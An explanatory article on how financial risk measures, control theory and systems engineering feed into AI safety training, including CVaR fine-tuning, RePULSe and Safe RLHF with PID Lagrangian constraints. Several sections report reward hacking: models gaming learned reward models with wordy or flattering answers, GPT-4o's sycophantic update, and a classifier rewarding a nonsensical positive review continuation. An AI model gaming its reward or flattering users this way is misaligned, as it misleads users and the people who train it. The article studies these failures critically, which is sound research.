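# Methods from financial risk management, control theory and systems engineering in AI safety

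## The source fields and the AI systems they are applied to

AI safety is the field of research on preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. Many of its methods come from older disciplines. Banks, control engineers and the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants have had to manage rare and expensive failures for decades, and AI researchers have adopted some of their mathematics, procedures and institutions. The borrowed methods include conditional value at risk from finance, control barrier functions from control theory, extreme value theory from statistics, and STPA, probabilistic risk assessment and safety cases from the engineering of hazardous systems. Some are used to train models, while others help companies decide whether to release them.

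In all these disciplines, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which is backed by more than 30 nations and international organisations, uses the same pair. The passage quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, also includes the mechanism by which the harm would come about. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply likelihood by severity, which gives an expected loss. By that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million equals a certain loss of $10,000, but a firm with $1 million in the bank could absorb the small loss and would not survive the large one. The $10 million loss lies in the tail of the distribution, which contains the rare, extreme outcomes. Much of risk management deals with tails because an average hides them.

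### Reinforcement learning

Several of the borrowed methods change how an AI system learns, so it helps to know what that learning consists of. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a system's behaviour by trial and error so that it earns more reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the parts with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F:

- The state is the situation at a given moment, here the temperature of the room, say 65°F.
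- The action is what the system does next: heater on or heater off.
- The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Strictly, it gives a probability to every available action.
- The reward is a number that scores the result. The thermostat gets 1 whenever the room is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise.
- The transition, or dynamics, is the way the state changes in response. The heater affects the room, but how fast the room warms or cools is a matter of physics.

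At the start the thermostat flips the heater on and off at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, training shifts the policy towards whatever earned more reward, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

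which is the expected total reward over $T$ steps, with $s_t$ for the state and $a_t$ for the action at step $t$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over everything chance can do, including the policy's own random choices. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: at $\gamma = 0.9$, a point of reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a point today. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes its numerical parameters. Nobody writes the rule by hand.

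Because $J$ is an average, a policy that very occasionally causes a disaster can score as well as one that never does, if it earns slightly more reward the rest of the time and the reward for the disaster is not hugely negative. The designer's intentions enter the formula only through the reward function $r$, so anything the designer wanted but left out of $r$ has no effect on training.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high reward without doing what the designer wanted. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) uses a video app as a running example. The app's users presumably want videos that are worth their time, but worth is hard to measure, so the designer rewards minutes watched. Suppose a viewer would leave satisfied after one good ten-minute film, but would spend an hour on clips that each break off before the ending. The hour earns six times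 the reward, so training moves the policy towards clips without endings. The algorithm has no bug, since it maximises exactly the quantity the designer specified. The paper concludes that the risks of reinforcement learning (RL) enter with the specification of the task, before the system has produced any output to inspect. It also concedes that the big platforms' recommenders relied mostly on other kinds of machine learning at the time, so the video app illustrates the mechanism and does not document an actual RL failure.

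### Learning from human feedback

A language model makes the problem of the reward harder, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by training a second model to supply the score. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 set the pattern, and Lambert gives its three steps with their approximate sizes:

1. Developers take a model that merely continues text and train it on some 10,000 examples of requests with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions.
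2. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. From these comparisons, on about 33,000 prompts, a reward model learns to score answers.
3. RL adjusts the language model so that its answers to about 31,000 further prompts score higher on the reward model.

The reward model learns from pairs. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, training reduces the loss

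$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big),$$

where $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead. Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt enters the formula, so the scores have no natural zero, and a score of 8 on one prompt need not mean the same as a score of 8 on another. That is harmless for ranking answers. It is less harmless for anyone who wants to set a fixed limit on the score, as engineers and bankers like to do.

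The RL step then maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The penalty term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model from which the RL step began. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which leaves the optimiser less room to increase reward.

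This setup is simpler than the thermostat's because it usually has no dynamics, meaning that the answer to one prompt does not determine the next prompt. This difference matters for methods from control theory. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the episode ends after the reward model scores the answer once. Conversations of several turns and agents that call software tools over many steps do have dynamics, and developers can model them as longer episodes.

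Since the reward model only approximates what people want, a policy can hack it too. Lambert's examples include confident, wordy answers that score well without being more helpful, and repeated rare words that happen to raise the score. Researchers at Anthropic measured the effect in 2022 by splitting a set of human comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They optimised a language model against the first reward model and checked the results with the second. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model's score no longer carried over to the second's. The second model also only approximated human judgement and was trained on the same kind of data, so the experiment probably measured only part of the gap between the score and what people want.

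A public case of over-optimisation followed in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely flattering. When a user claimed to be both a god and a prophet, the model called the claim "incredibly powerful". Lambert regards over-optimisation as unavoidable in RLHF, because the reward is a learned approximation, and sees the KL penalty as a way to limit it. Developers have since added training on tasks with rewards that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and leading models now go through many rounds of mixed training instead of going through the three steps once. A checkable reward is harder to exploit than a learned one, but a policy can still satisfy the checker without achieving the task's purpose.

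### What the source fields do

Financial risk management measures how much a bank, fund or insurer could lose and keeps the possible loss under a limit. Analysts estimate a distribution of gains and losses from past prices and hypothetical scenarios, and they focus mainly on the largest losses. A trader who reaches the limit, for example, must reduce their position. Organisation is as much a part of the field as statistics. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary, describes institutions where each type of risk has one person responsible for it, and these people meet regularly as a committee to compare new threats.

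Control theory deals with keeping a system within bounds by feedback. The system might be an aircraft, a chemical reactor or a room with a heater. A controller that runs through a fixed list of actions, whatever happens, is open-loop. A closed-loop controller measures the state and corrects for what it finds, so that it can absorb a gust of wind or an open window. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, write the usual starting point as

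$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \eta_t,$$

where $f$ describes how the system responds to an action and $\eta_t$ stands for outside disturbances. The engineer wants a proof that the state will stay near a target $s^*$. One standard route, leaving the disturbances aside, is to find a Lyapunov function $U$, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases from one step to the next under the chosen policy. It works like a measure of energy: if no step can add energy, a system that begins close to rest stays close to rest. Such a proof covers every state in the description at once, including states that no one has ever tried out. Finding $U$ takes skill and there is no general recipe for it. The proof also depends on $f$ being right.

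Systems engineering treats safety as a property of the whole system of machines, people and organisations. A pump can meet its specification, an alarm can sound on time and an operator can follow the manual, but the plant can still overheat because the manual describes an older pump. Testing each part separately would find nothing wrong. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in performance. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, and that a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it to outside users. They warn against "abstraction errors", by which they mean judging a company's overall risk from a study of one component.

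### Common roots and different starting points

Control theory stands in a closer relation to AI than finance or systems engineering does, because RL grew out of the same mathematics. Both fields rest on dynamic programming, a way of solving long decision problems by breaking them into single steps. The value $V^*(s)$ of a state is the total discounted reward that the best possible policy can expect from there onwards. It obeys the Bellman equation,

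$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big] \Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The best action in a state is thus the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of where it leads. With a known system and few states, a computer can solve this exactly. The trouble is that the number of states explodes: ten variables with a hundred levels each already make $10^{20}$ combinations.

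Both fields therefore turned to approximation, under different names. *Handling Control System Optimality* (2026) follows the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas in treating control science's "approximate dynamic programming" and computer science's reinforcement learning (RL) as largely equivalent methods with separate vocabularies. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, credits Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis with the formalism that most resembles today's RL. Control engineers usually describe the objective as minimising costs, while RL researchers describe it as maximising rewards.

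The two ways of thinking coincide in the linear quadratic regulator, a classic case in which the system is linear and the cost is quadratic. The lowest achievable future cost from a state is also a Lyapunov function, because each step reduces it by exactly the cost incurred in that step. One calculation therefore gives both the best controller and the proof that it is stable.

A control engineer usually starts with a model of the system, some version of $f$, while RL usually starts with samples, collected by running the policy and used to adjust it. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, describes RL as optimal control with unknown dynamics. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) similarly associates control theory with explicit models and provable guarantees, and many of RL's successes with sampling.

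RL and control theory have different research norms because they developed in different settings. Vernade and colleagues point out that RL developed in simulators, where a policy can fail millions of times without consequence, while control engineers worked on physical plants that had to keep running. A contribution to control theory normally needs a mathematical guarantee, whereas an RL researcher more often has to show a good benchmark score.

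Recht compared approaches to the linear quadratic regulator with unknown dynamics. Methods that worked directly from samples, without a model, were considerably less effective than the simple alternative of estimating a model first and then designing a controller for it. He found the same pattern in some harder, nonlinear problems. But his cases are physical control tasks, where an engineer has a fair idea what a model should look like, whereas in a conversation with a chatbot, $f$ would have to describe how a person replies.

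The division has exceptions on both sides. Some RL methods learn a model, and adaptive control has dealt with partly unknown systems since the 1960s. In a simulation by Vernade and colleagues, the damping of a simple mechanical system drops to a hundredth of its value partway through the run, and an adaptive controller retunes itself and keeps following its reference signal. But the controller only fills in unknown numbers within a structure that its designers supplied. They specify in advance the behaviour they want the system to imitate and the directions in which an action pushes it, and they assume that some setting of the controller can produce that behaviour.

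### Questions for each borrowed method

An AI Frontiers commentary suggests borrowing from industries that resemble AI. It says that AI risk changes fast, often involves an adversary, and covers many kinds of harm, much of which falls on society and not on the company responsible. It therefore recommends finance as a source for fast-moving risks and cybersecurity for adversarial ones, and considers nuclear power a poor model because its technology changes slowly. Resemblance between industries is a rough guide, so it makes more sense to examine individual methods. A procedure from a nuclear plant may work just as well when technology changes quickly, while a measure from a trading floor may require a record of daily prices that has no counterpart in AI.

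Three questions matter for each method. The first is what AI safety took from the source field, which may be an equation, a procedure, a kind of institution or little more than a word. The second is what assumption made the method work in that field, and whether a trained AI system, or the company that runs it, meets that assumption. For example, a stability proof assumes a correct $f$, and a loss limit assumes that somebody can add up the losses and has the authority to stop the trading. The third is what happened when researchers tried the method, including which system they used, what alternative they compared it with and how they measured success. A method may help in practice even though its assumption fails, in which case the test results are still valid but the original guarantee no longer applies. Or the assumption may hold in theory, but nobody has yet tried the method on anything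 larger than a toy system.

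## Conditional value at risk, a measure of bad outcomes from finance, as a training objective

Since the 1990s, banks have summarised the tail of their possible losses in a single number, value at risk (VaR). If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, its analysts expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, give the standard definition for a loss $Z$ and a confidence level $c$:

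$$\mathrm{VaR}_c(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge c\}.$$

Nothing in this definition depends on the size of the losses beyond the threshold. On the hundredth day the bank might lose $11 million or $10 billion, and its VaR would be $10 million either way. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which bankers usually call expected shortfall, is the average loss on those bad days. For a continuous distribution it is

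$$\mathrm{CVaR}_c(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[Z \mid Z \ge \mathrm{VaR}_c(Z)\big].$$

### Why finance changed its measure

VaR has a second flaw, which Philippe Artzner and three co-authors identified in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). They proposed four axioms for a sensible measure of risk and called a measure that meets all four coherent:

- Monotonicity: a position that loses at least as much as another in every case has at least as high a risk.
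- Translation invariance: adding a certain sum of cash reduces the risk by exactly that sum.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling a position doubles its risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two positions together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

VaR fails the last condition, because the VaR of two risks combined can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing $100. The 95% VaR of each loan is zero, since each has a 96% chance of losing nothing. The chance that at least one loses money is 7.84%, so the VaR of the pair is $100. A bank could bring the VaR back to zero by lending all the money to one borrower, which is the opposite of what a risk measure should encourage. The CVaR of each loan is $80 and that of the pair is about $103, well below the sum of $160.

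The financial crisis of 2007–2009 showed how costly the first flaw could be. Some positions, such as highly rated mortgage securities, paid a small steady income but lost heavily in a rare event, and VaR estimates based on prices from calm years were low. In 2012 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank capital, proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall in its rules for trading. It adopted the change in 2016, replacing VaR at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5%. For a bell curve the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 standard deviations for VaR and 2.34 for expected shortfall, so the change matters mainly when the tail is heavier.

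An average over the tail is only as reliable as the data used to estimate it, so the Basel Committee also required banks to calibrate CVaR to a period of severe stress. It kept VaR for checking forecasts against actual results because counting the days when losses exceed a threshold is easier than verifying an average of rare losses.

### The reward form

CVaR became practical as an objective in 2000, when R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev found a way to calculate it without knowing VaR first. Their formula minimises over a trial threshold, and the threshold that wins is the VaR. With rewards in place of losses, the bad tail lies at the low end, and $\alpha$ denotes the share of worst outcomes to average over. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use this version:

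$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta - Z,\, 0)\big]\Big\}.$$

In an invented example, policy A earns 10 in nine of ten equally likely cases and −40 in the tenth, while policy B always earns 4. A has the better mean, 5 against 4. To measure the worst 20% of outcomes, $\alpha$ is 0.2. With a threshold of $\eta = 10$, only A's tenth case falls short, by 50, so the expected shortfall is 5 and the formula gives $10 - 5/0.2 = -15$. Any other threshold gives a lower value; for example, $\eta = 4$ gives −18 and $\eta = 12$ gives −23. The result matches the average of A's two worst cases, −40 and 10. B scores 4, so this objective prefers B.

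Maximizing VaR would have led to choosing A, because the reward at the 20% mark is 10 for A and 4 for B. If the disaster gave a reward of −4,000 instead of −40, A's VaR would still be 10, but its CVaR would fall to −1,995.

The choice of $\alpha$, like the choice of measure, can change whether A or B ranks higher. For any $\alpha$ of at least 0.1, A's CVaR is $10 - 5/\alpha$, which exceeds B's when $\alpha$ is greater than $5/6$. At $\alpha = 1$, the tail is the whole distribution, so CVaR equals the mean.

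### From portfolios to policies

Rockafellar and Uryasev tested their method on portfolios and option hedging. In RL, losses come from a sequence of decisions, and the policy also affects which situations arise later. Chow and Ghavamzadeh looked for the policy with the lowest expected loss among those whose CVaR stays under a set limit. Their algorithm runs the current policy several times, then adjusts the threshold, the policy and a multiplier at different speeds. The threshold changes fastest because the policy update depends on where the tail begins. The policy changes more slowly, and the multiplier changes slowest. The multiplier raises the penalty on tail losses while CVaR is over the limit and lowers it once CVaR is under. Other researchers use the same technique to limit average loss.

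They proved that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal solution and tried it on an optimal stopping problem, in which the policy chooses when to stop. This task is very small by the standards of language models. Unlike in ordinary RL, the best action can also depend on how much cost has already accumulated, so the policy has to keep a running total. This matters less for a chatbot answer that gets a single score at the end, but it would matter for an agent that accumulates cost over many steps.

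### Risk-averse language models

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) brought CVaR into RLHF with a small change to its last step. Ordinary RLHF generates a batch of answers, scores them and updates the model on the whole batch. The risk-averse version updates the model only on the lowest-scoring answers. A model trained only on these would have few good answers to learn from, so the team started with a model already trained on positive or non-toxic text and used full batches at first. They then shrank the batch at a constant rate until only the worst share $\alpha$ was left.

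They tested the method on GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, both old and small by now. One task was to continue the opening of a real film review on a positive note. Two others were to continue Wikipedia discussion comments and passages from the RealToxicityPrompts collection without becoming toxic. Existing classifiers for sentiment and toxicity supplied the reward.

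On the most negative reviews, GPT-2's continuations had an average sentiment score of −2.61 before any fine-tuning. Ordinary RLHF raised it to −1.16 and the risk-averse version to −0.44, although both scores varied considerably across three training runs. The risk-averse model also produced less toxic text on the two toxicity tasks, scoring 2.06 and 2.83 compared with 1.69 and 2.56 for ordinary RLHF (higher is less toxic). With GPT-J, the risk-averse model scored −1.11 on the reviews and ordinary RLHF scored −1.51, in a single run on 70% of the training data. All of these scores are averages over the hardest prompts, so they give little information about how often a model produces something terrible in reply to an ordinary prompt, the rare event that motivates the method.

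Fluency fell slightly. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to a fixed sample of normal text, rose from 44.3 under ordinary RLHF to 47.4 for GPT-2, and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. The average sentiment score did not fall. On 5,000 test samples, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76, while perplexity rose from 46.3 to 48.6. This differs from the choice between policies A and B, where the safer policy's average reward is one point lower. Extra training on difficult prompts probably raised the average because ordinary training had left room for improvement on them.

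### One model for several levels of risk

Training a model this way fixes its $\alpha$, so a developer who wanted a stricter version for medical advice than for fiction would have to train two models. Liu and colleagues instead train a single model that takes $\alpha$ as an input. They add small sets of parameters to its attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, and a small network mixes these sets according to the chosen $\alpha$. A second network predicts the threshold $\eta$ for each prompt and risk level. In their main test model, these additions increased the number of parameters by about 1% and training time by about 8%.

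The two methods also define the tail differently. Chaudhary and colleagues rank answers to different prompts against each other, so the tail consists mostly of answers to difficult prompts. Liu and colleagues sample 32 answers to each prompt and take the tail from those. Their method suits learned reward models better, because the scores from such models may not be comparable across prompts.

Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, an even smaller model than GPT-2, with further tests on models of 2.8 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks were film reviews, RealToxicityPrompts, and Safe-RLHF, a set of safety prompts that covers 19 categories of harm. The team trained the adjustable model at $\alpha$ values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested it at levels in between. For each test prompt, they drew 64 answers and averaged the scores of the worst share. The table gives some of the results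 for Pythia-70M, and higher scores are better. The fixed policies use the method of Chaudhary and colleagues.

| Policy | Safe-RLHF, worst 20% | Safe-RLHF, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Separate policy for each test level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One adjustable policy | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

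The adjustable policy performs almost as well as separate models trained for each level. On the safety prompts, near-average training scored much lower on the worst fifth of answers and no higher on the broader measure. On the reviews, the strictest policy scored 0.79 on the worst 80% of answers, against 0.91 for the policy trained at that level. But the standard deviations on the review scores are around 0.25, so this is only weak evidence that caution lowers scores. The comparison also has no policy trained on the plain mean, so it doesn't measure the loss relative to ordinary RLHF.

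Conditional value at risk still requires someone to choose $\alpha$. Banking regulators set a single level of 97.5%, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no accepted procedure for choosing the level in a language model. They also warn that a user could adjust $\alpha$ in the wrong direction and get a less careful model, and they recommend that developers of high-stakes applications restrict its range and log the settings.

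### Scores in place of money

A bank measures all its losses in money, so they are comparable, and they eventually show up in its accounts. In RLHF, the loss is a low score from an imperfect reward model. If that model gives a harmful answer a high score, the answer stays out of the tail, and lowering $\alpha$ doesn't help. Training also pushes against good answers that end up in the tail because the model scored them too low.

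One of Chaudhary and colleagues' samples shows how a policy can score well without doing the task well. The prompt was a review that called the film awful and its plot stupid, and broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved", which makes little sense in that review, but the sentiment classifier gave it 0.69, against −1.50 for the continuation from ordinary RLHF.

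CVaR also needs a score whose size is meaningful, because it improves on VaR by taking the size of extreme losses into account. A reward model trained on comparisons learns how reliably people prefer one answer to another. Suppose annotators reject both a rude answer and instructions for making a bomb in 99 of 100 comparisons with the same good answer. The model should then score both about 4.6 points below the good answer, even though one is far more dangerous. Classifier scores can have an even narrower range. In the review and toxicity tests of Liu and colleagues, the score is a probability, so the worst answer can score at most one point below the best, and no answer can weigh as heavily as the −40 in the earlier example.

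Defenders of the method can reply that ordinary RLHF relies on the same reward model. Training on the tail doesn't make that model miss any more failures, and it puts more effort into the ones the model detects. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers training on the mean, but the method still depends on the lowest scores, where an unusually large error can by itself push an answer into the tail. Heavy-tailed errors of this kind come up again under extreme value theory.

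Liu and colleagues also checked their results with a second judge, the language model Gemma 4 31B, which rated answers for safety from 0 to 10. On the safety prompts, the untrained model never beat the adjustable model, and the separately trained policies beat the adjustable model in 52% to 56% of cases. These ratings broadly matched the original scores, which makes it less likely that the gains came only from exploiting one reward model. But Gemma may miss the same problems as the reward model. The team suggests having people score several answers to each prompt and averaging the worst scores, but has not yet done this.

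### The cost of sampling the tail

Learning from the tail wastes most of the data. At $\alpha = 0.01$, an algorithm that keeps only the worst answers discards 99 of every 100 it generates. The formula with $\eta$ softens the cut-off but still treats all answers above the threshold alike, so it has the same problem. Liu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the squared error of their estimates of the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model. This bound grows as $1/\alpha^2$, so going from the worst 10% to the worst 0.1% makes it 10,000 times larger, and the team would need about 10,000 times as many prompts per batch to bring it back down.

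The values of $\alpha$ in these experiments are also large compared with the frequency of the failures that worry developers. If one answer in 10,000 to a prompt were dangerous, then with 32 answers per prompt, such an answer would appear about once in 300 prompts. At $\alpha = 0.1$, dangerous answers would make up a thousandth of the tail, so the update would depend almost entirely on answers that are merely poor.

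Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that the difficulty gets worse as training succeeds. A model that rarely produces bad answers rarely generates examples to learn from. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce them on purpose. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the second model aims at the distribution

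$$\sigma(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-k\, r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model under training, $r$ is the reward and $k$ sets how strongly to favour low scores. The first factor keeps the search on answers that the main model might actually give, and the second directs it to the bad ones. Because the second model only approximates this distribution, the algorithm reweights its samples to correct for the mismatch. The main model then does ordinary RL on its own answers and, in the same step, lowers the probability of the bad answers. This is a close relative of CVaR training, with a smooth preference for low scores in place of a fixed worst share.

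In a first test, the small model DistilGPT2 continued "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or parts of words). With so few possible outputs, the team could calculate the exact probability of a swear word from its list. Ordinary RL reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress, while RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level at nearly the same average reward.

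The larger tests used SmolLM-135M and Llama-3.2-1B, with 20,000 prompts, some adversarial. The team counted an answer as bad if its reward fell below −5 for SmolLM, on a scale of roughly −7 to 7, or below −7 for Llama, on a scale of roughly −10 to 10. They chose these cut-offs by reading outputs. Most answers below the cut-offs were egregiously bad, but some bad answers scored higher and were not counted. RePULSe gave a better combination of average performance and frequency of bad answers than ordinary RL, though for SmolLM this was mainly where bad answers were already least frequent. It also seemed to resist an automated attack that searches for text to append to a prompt, but that test covered only ten prompts.

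RePULSe needs about twice the computation per training step, because both models have to generate answers. To allow for this, every method in the comparison got the same number of samples, so RePULSe's main model received only half as many updates as the models trained with other methods. RePULSe still worked when training was close to finished, but where there was a lot left to learn, ordinary RL with the full number of updates stayed far ahead. A well-trained model may also produce too few bad answers at first for the second model to learn what to look for. Nobody has yet shown that the search works at the scale of leading systems. If it did, the developer would also have a capable model trained to give harmful answers, and Zhao and colleagues warn of the damage if somebody stole or released it.

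## Feedback controllers that hold a cost under a limit during training

CVaR training changes which outcomes count towards the objective, but engineers often leave the objective unchanged and limit a second quantity instead. For example, a telephone network should carry as many calls as possible while keeping the average delay tolerable. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) sets out a theory of such problems, in which a single controller optimises one objective subject to limits on the others.

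A Markov decision process is the formal name for the combination of states, actions, rewards and transitions in the thermostat example. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit $d$. With $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total reward and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost, the task is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

The usual solution turns the limit into a price. Training maximises the Lagrangian,

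$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. At $\lambda = 2$, a change in behaviour that brings 3 more points of reward and one more unit of cost is still worthwhile, but at $\lambda = 4$ it isn't. Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the algorithm adjusts it after each batch of training:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + K_I\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

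### Why the cost overshoots

Training often starts with the penalty multiplier $\lambda$ at zero, so the policy first learns to earn reward without regard to cost. $\lambda$ rises only while the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. The high multiplier then pushes the cost well below the limit, $\lambda$ gradually falls, and the cost climbs again. Convergence proofs usually assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, as it does in Chow and Ghavamzadeh's algorithm. With such slow updates, many policies can break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

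Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control theory. The ordinary update adds up all past errors, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller produces exactly these swings. The standard remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional term for the current error and a derivative term for the rate of change. With $\Delta_k = J_{C,k} - d$ for the current excess and $I_k = \max(0, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)$ for the running sum, their rule is

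$$\lambda_k = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D \max(0,\, J_{C,k} - J_{C,k-1})\big).$$

Suppose the limit is 25 and both $K_I$ and $K_P$ are 0.1, with the derivative term switched off for now. The measured cost falls by 5 with each batch:

| Cost | Excess | Running sum | λ, integral only | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 5 | 15 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
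| 25 | 0 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 | −5 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The proportional term doubles the penalty weight at the first violation, and the weight then falls as the excess cost shrinks. Under integral control alone, the weight keeps rising while the cost is already falling. In the equations for the learning process, the proportional term damps oscillations, as added friction would on a spring.

The derivative term can raise the penalty weight before the cost exceeds the limit. Suppose the cost later rises from 15 to 22, the running sum is zero, and $K_D$ is also 0.1. The derivative term adds 0.7 and the proportional term subtracts 0.3, so the penalty weight is 0.4 even though the cost is still under the limit. The rule ignores decreases in cost, so the derivative term never slows an improvement.

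### Tests on simulated robots

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals across a floor with hazards. Contact with a hazard adds to the cost. The robots range from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints. With the ordinary update, the cost overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation across a wide range of settings, and the derivative term prevented overshoot in the cases they show.

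Raising $K_I$ far enough also stopped the oscillations, but $\lambda$ then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. The proportional term avoided much of this loss. In a plot of final reward against total violations during training, updates with the proportional term reached combinations of high reward and low violation that the ordinary update did not reach at any setting. Each point in the plot averaged four runs.

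Later evidence is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) compared PID control with an ordinary Lagrangian method on a partly different set of tasks and found no significant difference, even after considerable tuning. *LOCU* (2026) tried PID control on a task with several limits and got fairly stable results only in a narrow range of settings. The original robustness advantage may therefore apply mainly to problems with a single limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and reports smaller oscillations, but again only in simulation.

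### Limits on harm in language models

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the constraint to language model training. In ordinary RLHF, annotators give a single preference label, so they have to weigh helpfulness against harm. For the question "How to become a serial killer", a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but less safe. The team therefore had annotators rank helpfulness and harm separately, and trained a reward model on the first ranking and a cost model on the second. Agreement between annotators was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall preference.

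A limit also needs a score with a fixed zero, which comparisons between answers do not provide. Annotators therefore labelled each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, and training pushed the cost model to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. Reinforcement learning (RL) then trained the language model to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost under a limit. The multiplier followed a variant of the ordinary update, without the proportional and derivative terms of PID control.

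The team began with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and went through three rounds of collecting answers, training both scoring models and running RL. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model to find new prompts on which it failed. The share of answers to the evaluation prompts that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In head-to-head comparisons by people, the final model gained 364 Elo points over the original for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

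Much of that improvement could come from the new data and the attacks. Comparing the multiplier with fixed weights is a better test of its effect. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

The choice of limit is less principled than the method for enforcing it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) varied the limit and found, as expected, that a looser limit made answers more helpful and less safe. The paper settled on 1.495 because it gave a good balance between the two. A bank's loss limit reflects how much the bank can afford to lose, but 1.495 on a cost model's scale has no such meaning.

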